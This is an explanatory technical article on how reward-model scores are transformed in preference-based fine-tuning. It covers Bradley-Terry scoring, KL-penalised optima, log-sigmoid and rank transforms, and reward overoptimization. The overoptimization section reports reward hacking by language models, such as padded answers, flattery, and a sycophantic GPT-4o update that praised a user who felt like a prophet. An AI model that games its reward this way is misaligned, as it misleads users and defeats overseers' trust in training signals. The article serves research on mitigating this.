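# Concave transformations of reward-model scores in preference-based fine-tuning

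## How reward-model scores are learned and used in training

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on human preferences before releasing it. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called the reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores. A concave transformation, applied to the scores before training uses them, makes each further increase in score count for less, so a response that already scores high gains little from scoring higher. Whether this helps depends on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

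### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. The model from the first step, called the base policy (π0), stays fixed as a point of comparison, while a copy of it, called the policy (π), changes during the last step.

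*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians with the same title as the textbook, gives an example of a comparison from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The second answer was preferred, but the record doesn't show by how much. Developers accept such limited information because, for qualities like tone or safety, people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

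To get from order to numbers, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Training the reward model finds the network weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

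Only the gap between two scores enters the formula. Take two responses with scores 1 and 3 and add 100 to both: the gap is still 2 and the predicted preference still 88%. The added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. If C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt x alone, then

(r_A + C(x)) − (r_B + C(x)) = r_A − r_B,

and since people only ever compare responses to the same prompt, no quantity of comparisons can settle what C(x) is. A score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 3 on another therefore need not mean equal quality. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but that is a convention and the data do not require it.

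### The training objective and its optimum

The obvious way to use the scores would be to make their average as high as possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out where that leads: the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response and never says anything else. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the base policy:

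maximise: average of u(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

Here y is a response from the policy, and u is the number that training uses, ordinarily the score r itself. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). It is zero when π and π0 agree, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that were rare under π0. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still include this penalty.

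The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for u and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*. In practice developers use algorithms that improve the policy in small steps and only approximate this optimum, but the formula is what they are aiming at.

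Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is curt, B is good, and C is long and polished. The base policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 4. With u = r and β = 1, training multiplies the three probabilities by e^0 = 1, e^2 ≈ 7.4 and e^4 ≈ 54.6, then rescales them to sum to 1.

| Response | Score | Base policy | Trained, β = 2 | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 |
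|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (curt) | 0 | 50% | 21.5% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| B (good) | 2 | 40% | 46.7% | 33.2% | 6.8% |
| C (long, polished) | 4 | 10% | 31.8% | 61.2% | 93.0% |

Adding a constant to all three scores would change nothing in this table, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state as lemmas in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a shift that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. The unknown C(x) therefore affects neither when raw scores are used.

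### Same ranking, different policies

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a puzzle. Replace the score by any increasing function of it, and the ranking of the responses stays as it was. If the purpose of training is to move the model towards responses that people prefer, every such transform seems to serve it equally well. Yet the optimum depends on the sizes of the gaps in u, and a transform changes those. Here are three transforms of the same scores, all with β = 1:

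| Transform u | Values for A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (no transform) | 0, 2, 4 | 5.6% | 33.2% | 61.2% |
| √r | 0, 1.41, 2 | 17.3% | 57.0% | 25.6% |
| r²/2 | 0, 2, 8 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

Taking the square root of the scores makes B the most common response, while using half their square nearly eliminates it. The Bradley-Terry formula ties scores only to the chance of winning a comparison. The raw score is therefore not necessarily the right choice just because the reward model learned it, and a gap of 4 need not count for twice as much as a gap of 2 in training.

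The choice of transform has no effect when only the ranking of responses matters. As β shrinks to zero, all three transforms put all the probability on C. Best-of-k also depends only on the ranking. It leaves the language model unchanged, draws k responses from it and keeps the one with the highest score. With a single reward model, no increasing transform can change which response scores highest, but transforming scores before summing them over several reward models can change it. Researchers usually convert k into a KL divergence with the formula log k − (k − 1)/k to compare best-of-k with training. Using natural logarithms, 16 draws give about 1.8 nats.

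Transforming the scores can also make the trained policy depend on the prompt constant C(x). Adding 100 to the scores of A, B and C before taking square roots gives 10, 10.10 and 10.20, and the trained policy becomes 47.0%, 41.5% and 11.5%, close to the base policy. The original and shifted reward models agree on every possible comparison, yet the same transform produces very different language models. Wang and colleagues note that any non-linear transform has this sensitivity. Subtracting the score of a chosen response to the same prompt before applying the transform removes it, because both scores contain the same C(x).

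### Overoptimization

High reward-model scores are not always reliable, which is one reason to prefer some transforms over others. A reward model approximates human judgement from a limited set of comparisons, and some responses score well only because of the model's errors. In overoptimization, or reward hacking, the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the actual quality of responses stalls or falls.

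OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-k, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

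The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score's gain:

- best-of-k: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The number a describes the early gains, and b describes the damage. On the best-of-k curve, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using data up to k = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to k = 60,000. Bigger proxies had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

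Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Response C in the example above might be a case of this, and plain training on its score took it from 10% to 61%. Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy would not explain the fall, because selecting for a high proxy score would then still raise the gold score, only more slowly.

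"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The paper includes the caveat that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. A transform changes which responses gain probability at the expense of which others, whereas the penalty coefficient β only scales all the score gaps together.

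No people took part in these experiments, and the gold model's labels contained no mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with openly available models, flipped a quarter of the labels to roughly match the rate at which human annotators disagree, and again found overoptimization. Scoring each response by the lowest of five reward models removed it for best-of-k, and also for reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

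More data helps, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons M, they looked for the largest gold gain that any amount of optimisation could reach. It grew in line with √(log M), a quantity that creeps from 2.5 to 3.6 as M rises five-hundredfold from 600 to 300,000. (Plain log M fit the smallest proxy's results almost as well; growth in proportion to M or √M did not.) The pattern held for best-of-k and also when they reweighted a pool of sampled responses by the exponential formula above. They also proved a matching limit in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards: the gain is at most

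s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, s the spread of the true rewards and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further movement away from the base policy cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks overoptimization.

Lambert calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They attribute the problem to compressing many human aims into one number, with padded answers and flattery among the common results. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. The updated model congratulated one user who had said they felt like a god and a prophet.

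### Concave and saturating curves

If the highest scores are the least reliable, a natural response is to transform the scores so that the highest ones count for less. A transform is concave if each further point of score adds less than the one before. Economists use the same shape to describe risk aversion, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average. A transform is saturating if it levels off towards an upper limit. Transforms often have both properties, but neither implies the other.

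| Score r | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Concave? | Saturating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | only trivially (a straight line) | no |
| √r | 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.83 | yes | no |
| 1 − e^(−r) | 0 | 0.865 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 1.000 | yes | yes, at 1 |
| σ(r − 4) | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | only above r = 4 | yes, at 1 |

The square root grows without limit, so a large enough score can still give a response any amount of probability. The sigmoid in the last row has an upper limit, but it is convex below a score of 4. Going from 0 to 2 adds 0.10 and going from 2 to 4 adds 0.38, so a poor response gains less from an improvement than a middling one does. The log-sigmoid transform, log σ(r − reference value), is concave everywhere and has an upper limit of zero.

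With u = 1 − e^(−r) and β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 29.1%, 55.3% and 15.5%. C no longer dominates, but A, the curt reply, is now far more likely than under the raw score, which gave it 5.6%. The transformation depends only on the score, so it shrinks C's advantage over B by the same amount whether C's extra two points came from a better answer or from padding.

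## The log-sigmoid transform and its reference value

Many functions flatten at high scores, and that shape alone gives no reason to choose one over another, or to start the flattening at a score of 2 rather than 6. Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid by first stating what training should produce and then solving for the transform that achieves it. They treat each response as either good or not good, and the trained model should answer a prompt as the base policy would if it gave only good responses.

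### From "good" to a formula

Let P(good | x, y) be the probability that a person would call response y to prompt x good. It is a probability because people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the base policy's good responses:

P(y | x, good) = π0(y|x) · P(good | x, y) / P(good | x).

The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so the rule multiplies each response's base probability by its chance of being good and then rescales. In principle, one could sample from this distribution without training, by drawing responses from the base policy until a person judges one to be good. Training avoids the need to generate and judge all the rejected responses.

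Wang and colleagues then add a dial for how strongly training should favour good responses, by raising the probability to the power 1/β:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

With β = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With β = 0.5 the probability is squared, which gives the chance that two independent judges both call the response good. With β = 0.1 it is raised to the tenth power, which gives the chance that ten independent judges all do.

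The KL-penalised objective has the optimum π0(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), rescaled. For this to equal the target, exp(u/β) has to equal P(good)^(1/β), and taking logarithms gives

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

Korbak and colleagues had already interpreted the exponential optimum as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Wang and colleagues reverse this reasoning, starting from the evidence ("this response is good") and working out which reward would express it. This step sets the curve's upper limit before any sigmoid is applied, because a probability cannot exceed one and so its logarithm cannot exceed zero.

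The remaining step is to get P(good) from a reward model. If people labelled single responses as good or bad, fitting a reward model to those labels makes r the log-odds that a response is good, so P(good) = σ(r) and u = log σ(r). Comparisons are harder to use. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep-learning theory, describes fitting a reward model to them as logistic regression on reward differences, so a score of 3 gives log-odds only when a second score is subtracted from it.

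Wang and colleagues supply the second score through their definition of "good". They call a response good if a person would prefer it to some chosen reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that directly, as σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The transform is then

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

By their Theorem 1, training on this u produces the target distribution if the Bradley-Terry model holds and training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. They call u the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation.

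The three responses from before have scores of 0, 2 and 4 and base probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. If the reference response scores 2, A (curt) beats it 11.9% of the time, B (good) 50% and C (long, polished) 88.1%. Multiplying these win rates by the base probabilities gives 6.0%, 20.0% and 8.8%, which add up to 34.8%. Dividing each product by that total gives the trained policy's probabilities at β = 1, which are 17.1% for A, 57.5% for B and 25.3% for C. Training on the raw scores gave C 61.2%.

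B's score equals the reference value, so B counts as good only half the time. A strict threshold would instead count every response that scores at least the reference value as good. This would remove A and leave B and C at 80% and 20%, the same ratio as before. The log-sigmoid is softer because it follows the Bradley-Terry model of human choice, in which people sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response.

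Theorem 1 assumes the reward model's scores are correct, and the flattening follows from the definition of the goal. If the transform also protects against overoptimization, that is a side effect, and it depends on the reward model making its errors where the curve is flat.

### Strong and weak responses

Write z for the centred score, r − r_ref. The table shows how the transform treats it.

| Centred score z | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
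|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| log σ(z) | −6.00 | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.002 |
| Slope | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

When a score is well below the reference value, the transformed score is almost equal to z, so raising the score by one point raises the transformed score by nearly one point. Well above the reference value, the same increase adds almost nothing. The slope equals 1 − σ(z), the chance that the response loses to the reference, so training gains less from raising a score as that chance falls.

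Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two strong responses, one that beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another that beats it with probability 0.999. Their odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so their raw scores are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by e^2.3, or about 10. Training on transformed scores multiplies that ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

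The transform makes little difference among responses that score far below the reference. If one response beats the reference 1% of the time and another only 0.1%, the first gains a factor of about 10 over the second with or without the transform. The log-sigmoid therefore keeps the pressure to favor bad responses over worse ones but removes most of the pressure to choose among excellent ones.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for wanting this. First, if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between two responses that nearly always beat it. Second, a reward model learned from noisy comparisons probably can't distinguish a win probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999, so a tenfold change in probability would mostly reflect noise.

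*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the second reason. It compares the reward model's implied probability that a trained policy's response beats one from the base policy with how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained policy's response. The two were correlated, but less strongly above an implied probability of about 0.8. That figure may not apply to larger reward models, because the judge was a model and the reward model was small and predicted about 70% of held-out comparisons correctly.

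The log-sigmoid may flatten rather late. A response with a 0.8 probability of being preferred to the reference has a centred score of 1.4, where the slope is still 0.2. Fu and colleagues measured scores against ordinary base-policy responses. Wang and colleagues usually set the reference at the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores, which moves the bend in the curve further up. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the reference from the mean to the 85th percentile increases the slope at a score 1.4 above the mean from 0.2 to about 0.4.

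The factor of 1.01 also assumes β = 1, and Wang and colleagues trained with much smaller coefficients. They needed a smaller β for transformed scores than for raw ones to reach the same KL divergence, because moving the policy further gains little once its scores have flattened. For helpfulness, β ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed scores. At the smallest transformed value, 1/β is 49, and the factor between the two strong responses becomes 1.56. At the smallest raw value, the factor of 10 becomes more than 200 billion. Actual training only approximates these optima, but the contrast between the two methods clearly remains at small β. The strong responses are less nearly equal, however, because the factor now compares the chances that 49 judges would all prefer each response to the reference, and small differences add up over 49 judges.

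### Setting the reference value

The reference value sets where the curve bends. Wang and colleagues want it to represent a good response that the model being fine-tuned can realistically achieve, and to lie in a range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. These criteria can conflict, because a very high reference may fall in a range where the reward model had little training data.

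For harmlessness, they sampled several variations of a canned refusal, "I can't answer that", and used their scores to set the reference value, since almost any of these is harmless enough. A response counts as harmless if a person judging harmlessness would prefer it to such a refusal.

A refusal is no use as a standard of helpfulness, so there they relied on the base policy's own responses. They drew 64 responses to each prompt, scored them, and computed the mean and standard deviation. They then trained one model to predict the mean from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. Assuming that each prompt's scores follow a normal distribution, any percentile can be written as

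r_ref(x) = mean(x) + s · standard deviation(x).

Setting s to about 0.7 gives the 75th percentile, and about 1.04 gives the 85th, their default for helpfulness. The same two models therefore work for every percentile, and the estimate uses all 64 scores. Reading the 85th percentile off the sorted list would be noisier, because only about ten of the 64 responses lie above it. However, the estimate is inaccurate whenever a prompt's scores are skewed or fall into separate clusters. When Fu and colleagues re-implemented the transform, they simply fitted a normal distribution directly to the scores of the sampled reference responses.

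The table shows how the three-response example changes with the reference value. All rows use β = 1, and the second column gives the chance that a response from the base policy counts as good.

| Reference value | Good responses from base policy | A (curt) | B (good) | C (long, polished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99% | 49.6% | 40.3% | 10.1% |
| 0 | 70% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 35% | 17.1% | 57.5% | 25.3% |
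| 4 | 11% | 8.4% | 44.7% | 46.9% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 5.7% | 33.5% | 60.9% |
| (raw scores) | – | 5.6% | 33.2% | 61.2% |

If the reference is too low, nearly every response already counts as good, so training barely changes the policy. The values in the first row are all within half a percentage point of the base policy's. If the reference is too high, every response lies on the straight part of the curve, where the transform only subtracts a constant, so training produces the same policy as raw scores would. Here the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores is 2, since A accounts for the lowest 50% and B for the next 40%. B does best in the row with that reference, though the best row could be different for another set of scores.

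A well-chosen reference value can also become less useful as the policy's scores rise during training. By the end, most responses may exceed a reference that only 15% exceeded at the start, and the transformed scores then provide little further training signal. Wang and colleagues consider this desirable as long as the reference was good enough to begin with.

Wang and colleagues chose lower references when they trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. For helpfulness, they used the base policy's median with best-of-k and its 75th percentile with reinforcement learning, reasoning that pursuing two goals at once is hard enough to keep the policy from reaching the flat part of the transform too soon. They say these settings are probably not the best available. The reference also acts as a weight, because lowering it for one attribute makes that attribute's scores flatten earlier, and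 training then concentrates on the other. An earlier workshop paper by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, *Reward Model Aggregation*, had already stressed the importance of proper reference values.

### Why each prompt needs its own

The log-sigmoid transform subtracts the reference value from each score and then applies the log-sigmoid curve. Wang and colleagues tested each step separately on the helpfulness task and found that only the combination improved on the raw scores. Subtracting the reference value alone gave the same results as the raw scores. Applying the curve alone, which is equivalent to using a reference value of 0 for every prompt, gave worse results.

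The first result is what the mathematics predicts, since a shift that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Yet *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a subtraction as a method in its own right. The method samples several base-policy responses to each prompt before training, scores them, and subtracts their average score from the reward during training. Since the optimal policy stays the same, any benefit must come from changes to the training process, such as less noisy estimates of the updates. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, any such benefit was too small to show.

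The second result follows from the unknown constant C(x) in each prompt's scores. If a developer sets the reference at 0 for all prompts, the result for A, B and C is the second row of the table. Another reward model could agree with the first on every comparison but score this prompt's responses 4 points higher. A reference of 0 would then have the same effect as −4 had before, and the policy would barely change. If the second model instead scored them 8 points lower than the first, a reference of 0 would have the same effect as 8 had before, and the policy would be almost the same as with raw scores.

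Tuning the constant wouldn't solve this, because even a value that suited the average prompt would be too high for some prompts and too low for others. *Poolwise*, a 2026 paper on comparing scores between prompts, shows that the share of score variation that lies between prompts can take any value from zero to just below one without changing the Bradley-Terry loss or the ranking of responses to any prompt.

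*Poolwise* points out that if people rate single responses and the reward model learns to predict the ratings, the training loss pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. A fixed reference such as "four out of five" then has a meaning. The log-sigmoid would still need a new justification, since the sigmoid of a difference between two ratings is not in general the probability of winning a comparison. With the yes/no labels in the first step of the derivation, the score is already the log-odds of being good, so a fixed reference has a meaning and the log-sigmoid needs no new justification.

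Fu and colleagues found the same need for a prompt-specific reference with other curves. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on rewards shaped by the sigmoid and by the hyperbolic tangent, which has the same S-shape but runs from −1 to 1. Models trained with a reference subtracted consistently had higher win rates, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, than those trained without one. They attribute this to faster learning. The policy starts as a copy of the base policy, so its centred scores begin near zero, where these curves are steepest, while uncentred scores may begin on a flat part. Because an S-shaped curve is flat at both ends, a misplaced reference can stall learning in either direction, whereas the log-sigmoid is flat only at the top.

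The reference didn't have to be precise. Fu and colleagues varied the number of reference responses per prompt from one to ten, averaging the sigmoid over them, and the training curves looked much alike. A single random response from the base policy gives only a crude estimate of a percentile, but subtracting its score still cancels C(x), which seems to have mattered most. It is less clear that the log-sigmoid would work as well with an imprecise reference, because it has no lower limit, and a reference that happened to be too high would put nearly all responses on its straight part.

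### Ranks in place of a reference value

A response can also count as good if it outscores a fresh draw from the base policy, rather than one fixed response. The probability of this is the response's rank, C, the fraction of base-policy responses that score lower. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this rank where Wang and colleagues use σ(r − r_ref). Any increasing transform of a prompt's scores, including adding a constant, leaves the ranks unchanged, so they depend on neither the arbitrary constant nor the size of the score gaps.

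Substituting u = log C into the exponential optimum gives a distribution proportional to π0(y|x) · C^(1/β). Best-of-k returns a particular response when one of the k draws is that response and the other k − 1 all score lower. If no two responses tie, the probability of this is proportional to π0(y|x) · C^(k−1). The two distributions are therefore the same when 1/β = k − 1, so best-of-16 corresponds to β = 1/15. Best-of-k thus fits the scheme of Wang and colleagues with a different definition of "good", and Balashankar and colleagues note that the logarithm of the rank recovers the objective of methods that train a model to imitate best-of-k.

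They also scored 100 base-policy responses to each of ten random prompts from a helpfulness dataset and plotted score against rank. The relationship differed from prompt to prompt, so the same score could go to a mediocre response to one prompt and an outstanding response to another.

Estimating ranks takes many more samples than estimating a single reference value. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses per prompt. By the bound they cite, there is a 95% probability that every estimated rank is within 0.14 of the true one. Halving that error takes four times as many responses. Any response that beats all 100 gets a rank of 1, so the estimated ranks can't distinguish among the policy's responses once they reliably beat the whole sample.

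Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, train on the rank itself, without the logarithm. They use ranks because the base policy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the normalising factor Z(x) is always the same known number, β(e^(1/β) − 1). They calculate that estimating Z(x) from raw, normally distributed scores at β = 0.1 would take around 10^40 samples. Drawing more reference responses improved their results, whereas one was enough for Fu and colleagues. This is probably because a rank computed from a single reference can only be 0 or 1, while σ(r − r_ref) still reflects the size of the difference between the two scores.

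## What the choice of curve assumes about the goal and the unit of score

The log-sigmoid follows from the goal of imitating the base policy's good responses. A developer with a different goal would get a different curve. Preference comparisons can't show which goal is right, because they only record which of two responses someone chose.

### Three goals and their curves

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write the possible goals in a common form. Let q be the probability that a person prefers the policy's response y to a comparison response y′, drawn from some fixed source such as the base policy. Training then maximises

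average of h(q) − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where h can be any function that never decreases.

Suppose h gives the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). The Bradley-Terry formula gives q = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), so the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the comparison responses turns r(y′) into a constant for the prompt, which doesn't affect the optimum. Ordinary training on raw scores therefore maximises the expected log-odds of being preferred. Developers who leave the scores untransformed adopt this objective by default, though few would name it as their aim.

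With h(q) = q, the goal is simply to win as many comparisons as possible. Fu and colleagues train on this quantity in the method they call Preference As Reward (PAR), which uses

u(x, y) = average over m of σ(r(x, y) − r_ref,m(x)),

where the r_ref,m are the scores of M reference responses from the base policy, ten by default. Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats one reference. With h(q) = log q and a single fixed reference, the goal becomes the log-sigmoid's.

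The table shows how much a ten-percentage-point gain in the probability of being preferred is worth under each goal, depending on the starting probability.

| Training on | h(q) | 1% → 11% | 50% → 60% | 89% → 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw score | log(q/(1 − q)) | 2.50 | 0.41 | 2.50 |
| sigmoid (PAR) | q | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| log-sigmoid | log q | 2.40 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

With raw scores, raising the probability of winning from 89% to 99% is worth six times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues remark that this may be undesirable. The log-sigmoid still gives a large value to steps near 0%, but not to steps near 100%. The sigmoid values every ten-point step equally because it is a straight line when plotted against the probability of winning, although it flattens at both ends when plotted against the score.

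The sigmoid's values span a much smaller range, so β has to differ between the curves for a fair comparison of the policies. In the table below, each policy for the three-response example is about 0.26 nats from the base policy. PAR uses random base-policy responses as references, and the log-sigmoid uses B.

| Training on | β | A (curt) | B (good) | C (long, polished) | Beats a random base-policy response |
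|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw score | 2 | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% | 65.3% |
| sigmoid (PAR) | 0.294 | 19.4% | 51.4% | 29.2% | 65.4% |
| log-sigmoid | 1 | 17.1% | 57.5% | 25.3% | 65.3% |

The mix of responses changes noticeably, but the win rate hardly changes. PAR leads by a tenth of a percentage point on the measure it was designed to maximise.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that preference data do not determine h. They ask which ways of grading a language model follow from the data alone, and impose two conditions. For one prompt and two fixed responses, the grade must rise with q, the probability that people prefer the model's response. For a mixture of models, prompts or comparison responses, the grade must be the weighted average of the separate grades. The only grades that satisfy both conditions are averages of h(q), where h can be any strictly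 increasing function. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds and there is no KL penalty, the optimum for every such h is to always give the highest-scoring response. The choice of h matters because of the penalty and because real training stops well short of that optimum.

They also trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with all three choices of h on two datasets, using four values of β and three ways of estimating q. They graded the results by plain win rate, which should have favoured h(q) = q, but no choice of h consistently had the highest win rate. The final training loss predicted win rate far better than h did, so at this scale the choice of goal mattered little compared with the difficulty of reaching any of them.

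### The argument for a bounded curve

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to raw scores because the log-odds are unbounded. If every recorded comparison favours y over y′, the Bradley-Terry formula can match that 100% preference only with an infinite gap in score, and the optimal policy then never produces y′, whatever the value of β. If the base policy gave the two responses equal probability, dropping y′ completely adds a finite penalty of β · log 2, which cannot offset the infinite gain in score.

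Recorded preferences are often unanimous only because the sample is small. If 80% of people prefer y, three people chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time. With a single comparison, the recorded frequency is always 0% or 100%.

A bounded h avoids the problem because the KL penalty still works when the recorded preference is unanimous. For example, let h(q) = q, and suppose y and y′ are equally likely before training, y is always preferred, and comparison responses are drawn from the same pair. Counting a match against itself as half a win, y beats a random comparison response 75% of the time and y′ does so 25% of the time. Training multiplies the ratio of y's probability to that of y′ by e^(0.5/β), which raises y's probability from 50% to 62% at β = 1 and to 99.3% at β = 0.1.

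The objection applies most strongly to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), a similar method with h(q) = q. They acknowledge that ordinary RLHF is less affected in practice, because reward models tend to underfit unanimous preferences and give finite scores.

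The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. If y′ lost every recorded comparison with the reference, a perfect fit would give it a transformed score of minus infinity, and the optimal policy would never produce y′, whatever the value of β. That is the right outcome if y′ really is never good, but it may well be a mistake if the record consists of three comparisons. On this argument the sigmoid is safer because it has a lower limit, but near that limit it barely distinguishes among the worst responses, where the log-sigmoid keeps its full slope.

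The sigmoid isn't the only bounded choice either. Setting h(q) = q² would cap the gain just as well. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues choose the identity because they find it a particularly natural case.

### Curves for responses that someone will filter

All of these goals assume that the user gets one response, drawn at random from the trained policy, but often the response is selected from several. A developer may draw four responses and show the user the best, or an attacker may repeat a harmful request many times and keep the worst reply. Balashankar and colleagues ask which curve to train with if the developer knows in advance how responses will be selected.

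If a policy gives an excellent response 30% of the time and a useless one otherwise, a user who sees one response will usually be disappointed, but the best of four will be excellent 76% of the time. When the user gets the best of four, the useless responses do little harm, so training should aim for excellent responses and tolerate failures. The opposite holds against an attacker. If 5% of a policy's responses are harmful, four attempts will produce at least one harmful response 19% of the time, and improving the safe responses doesn't reduce that chance.

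Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any such selection procedure there is some transformed reward for which ordinary KL-penalised training gives the best policy. The transformed reward for a response is the rate at which the final win rate would rise if the policy produced that response slightly more often. This rate depends on the policy being trained, and the policy depends on the reward, so the two have to be solved for together, which takes too much computation for a real language model.

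They avoid this problem by using ranks instead of scores. If the selection procedure also depends only on ranks, and no two responses tie, the win rate and KL divergence are the same for every base policy and reward model. They could therefore search for good curves on a simple simulated model and reuse them for large models.

| How responses are selected | Curves that did well in simulation | Shape |
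|---|---|---|
| one random draw | rank, log(rank) | straight, concave |
| best of 2 | exp(5 · rank) | convex |
| best of 4 | exp(10 · rank) | steeply convex |
| worst of 2 | −exp(−5 · rank) | concave |
| worst of 4 | −exp(−10 · rank) | steeply concave |

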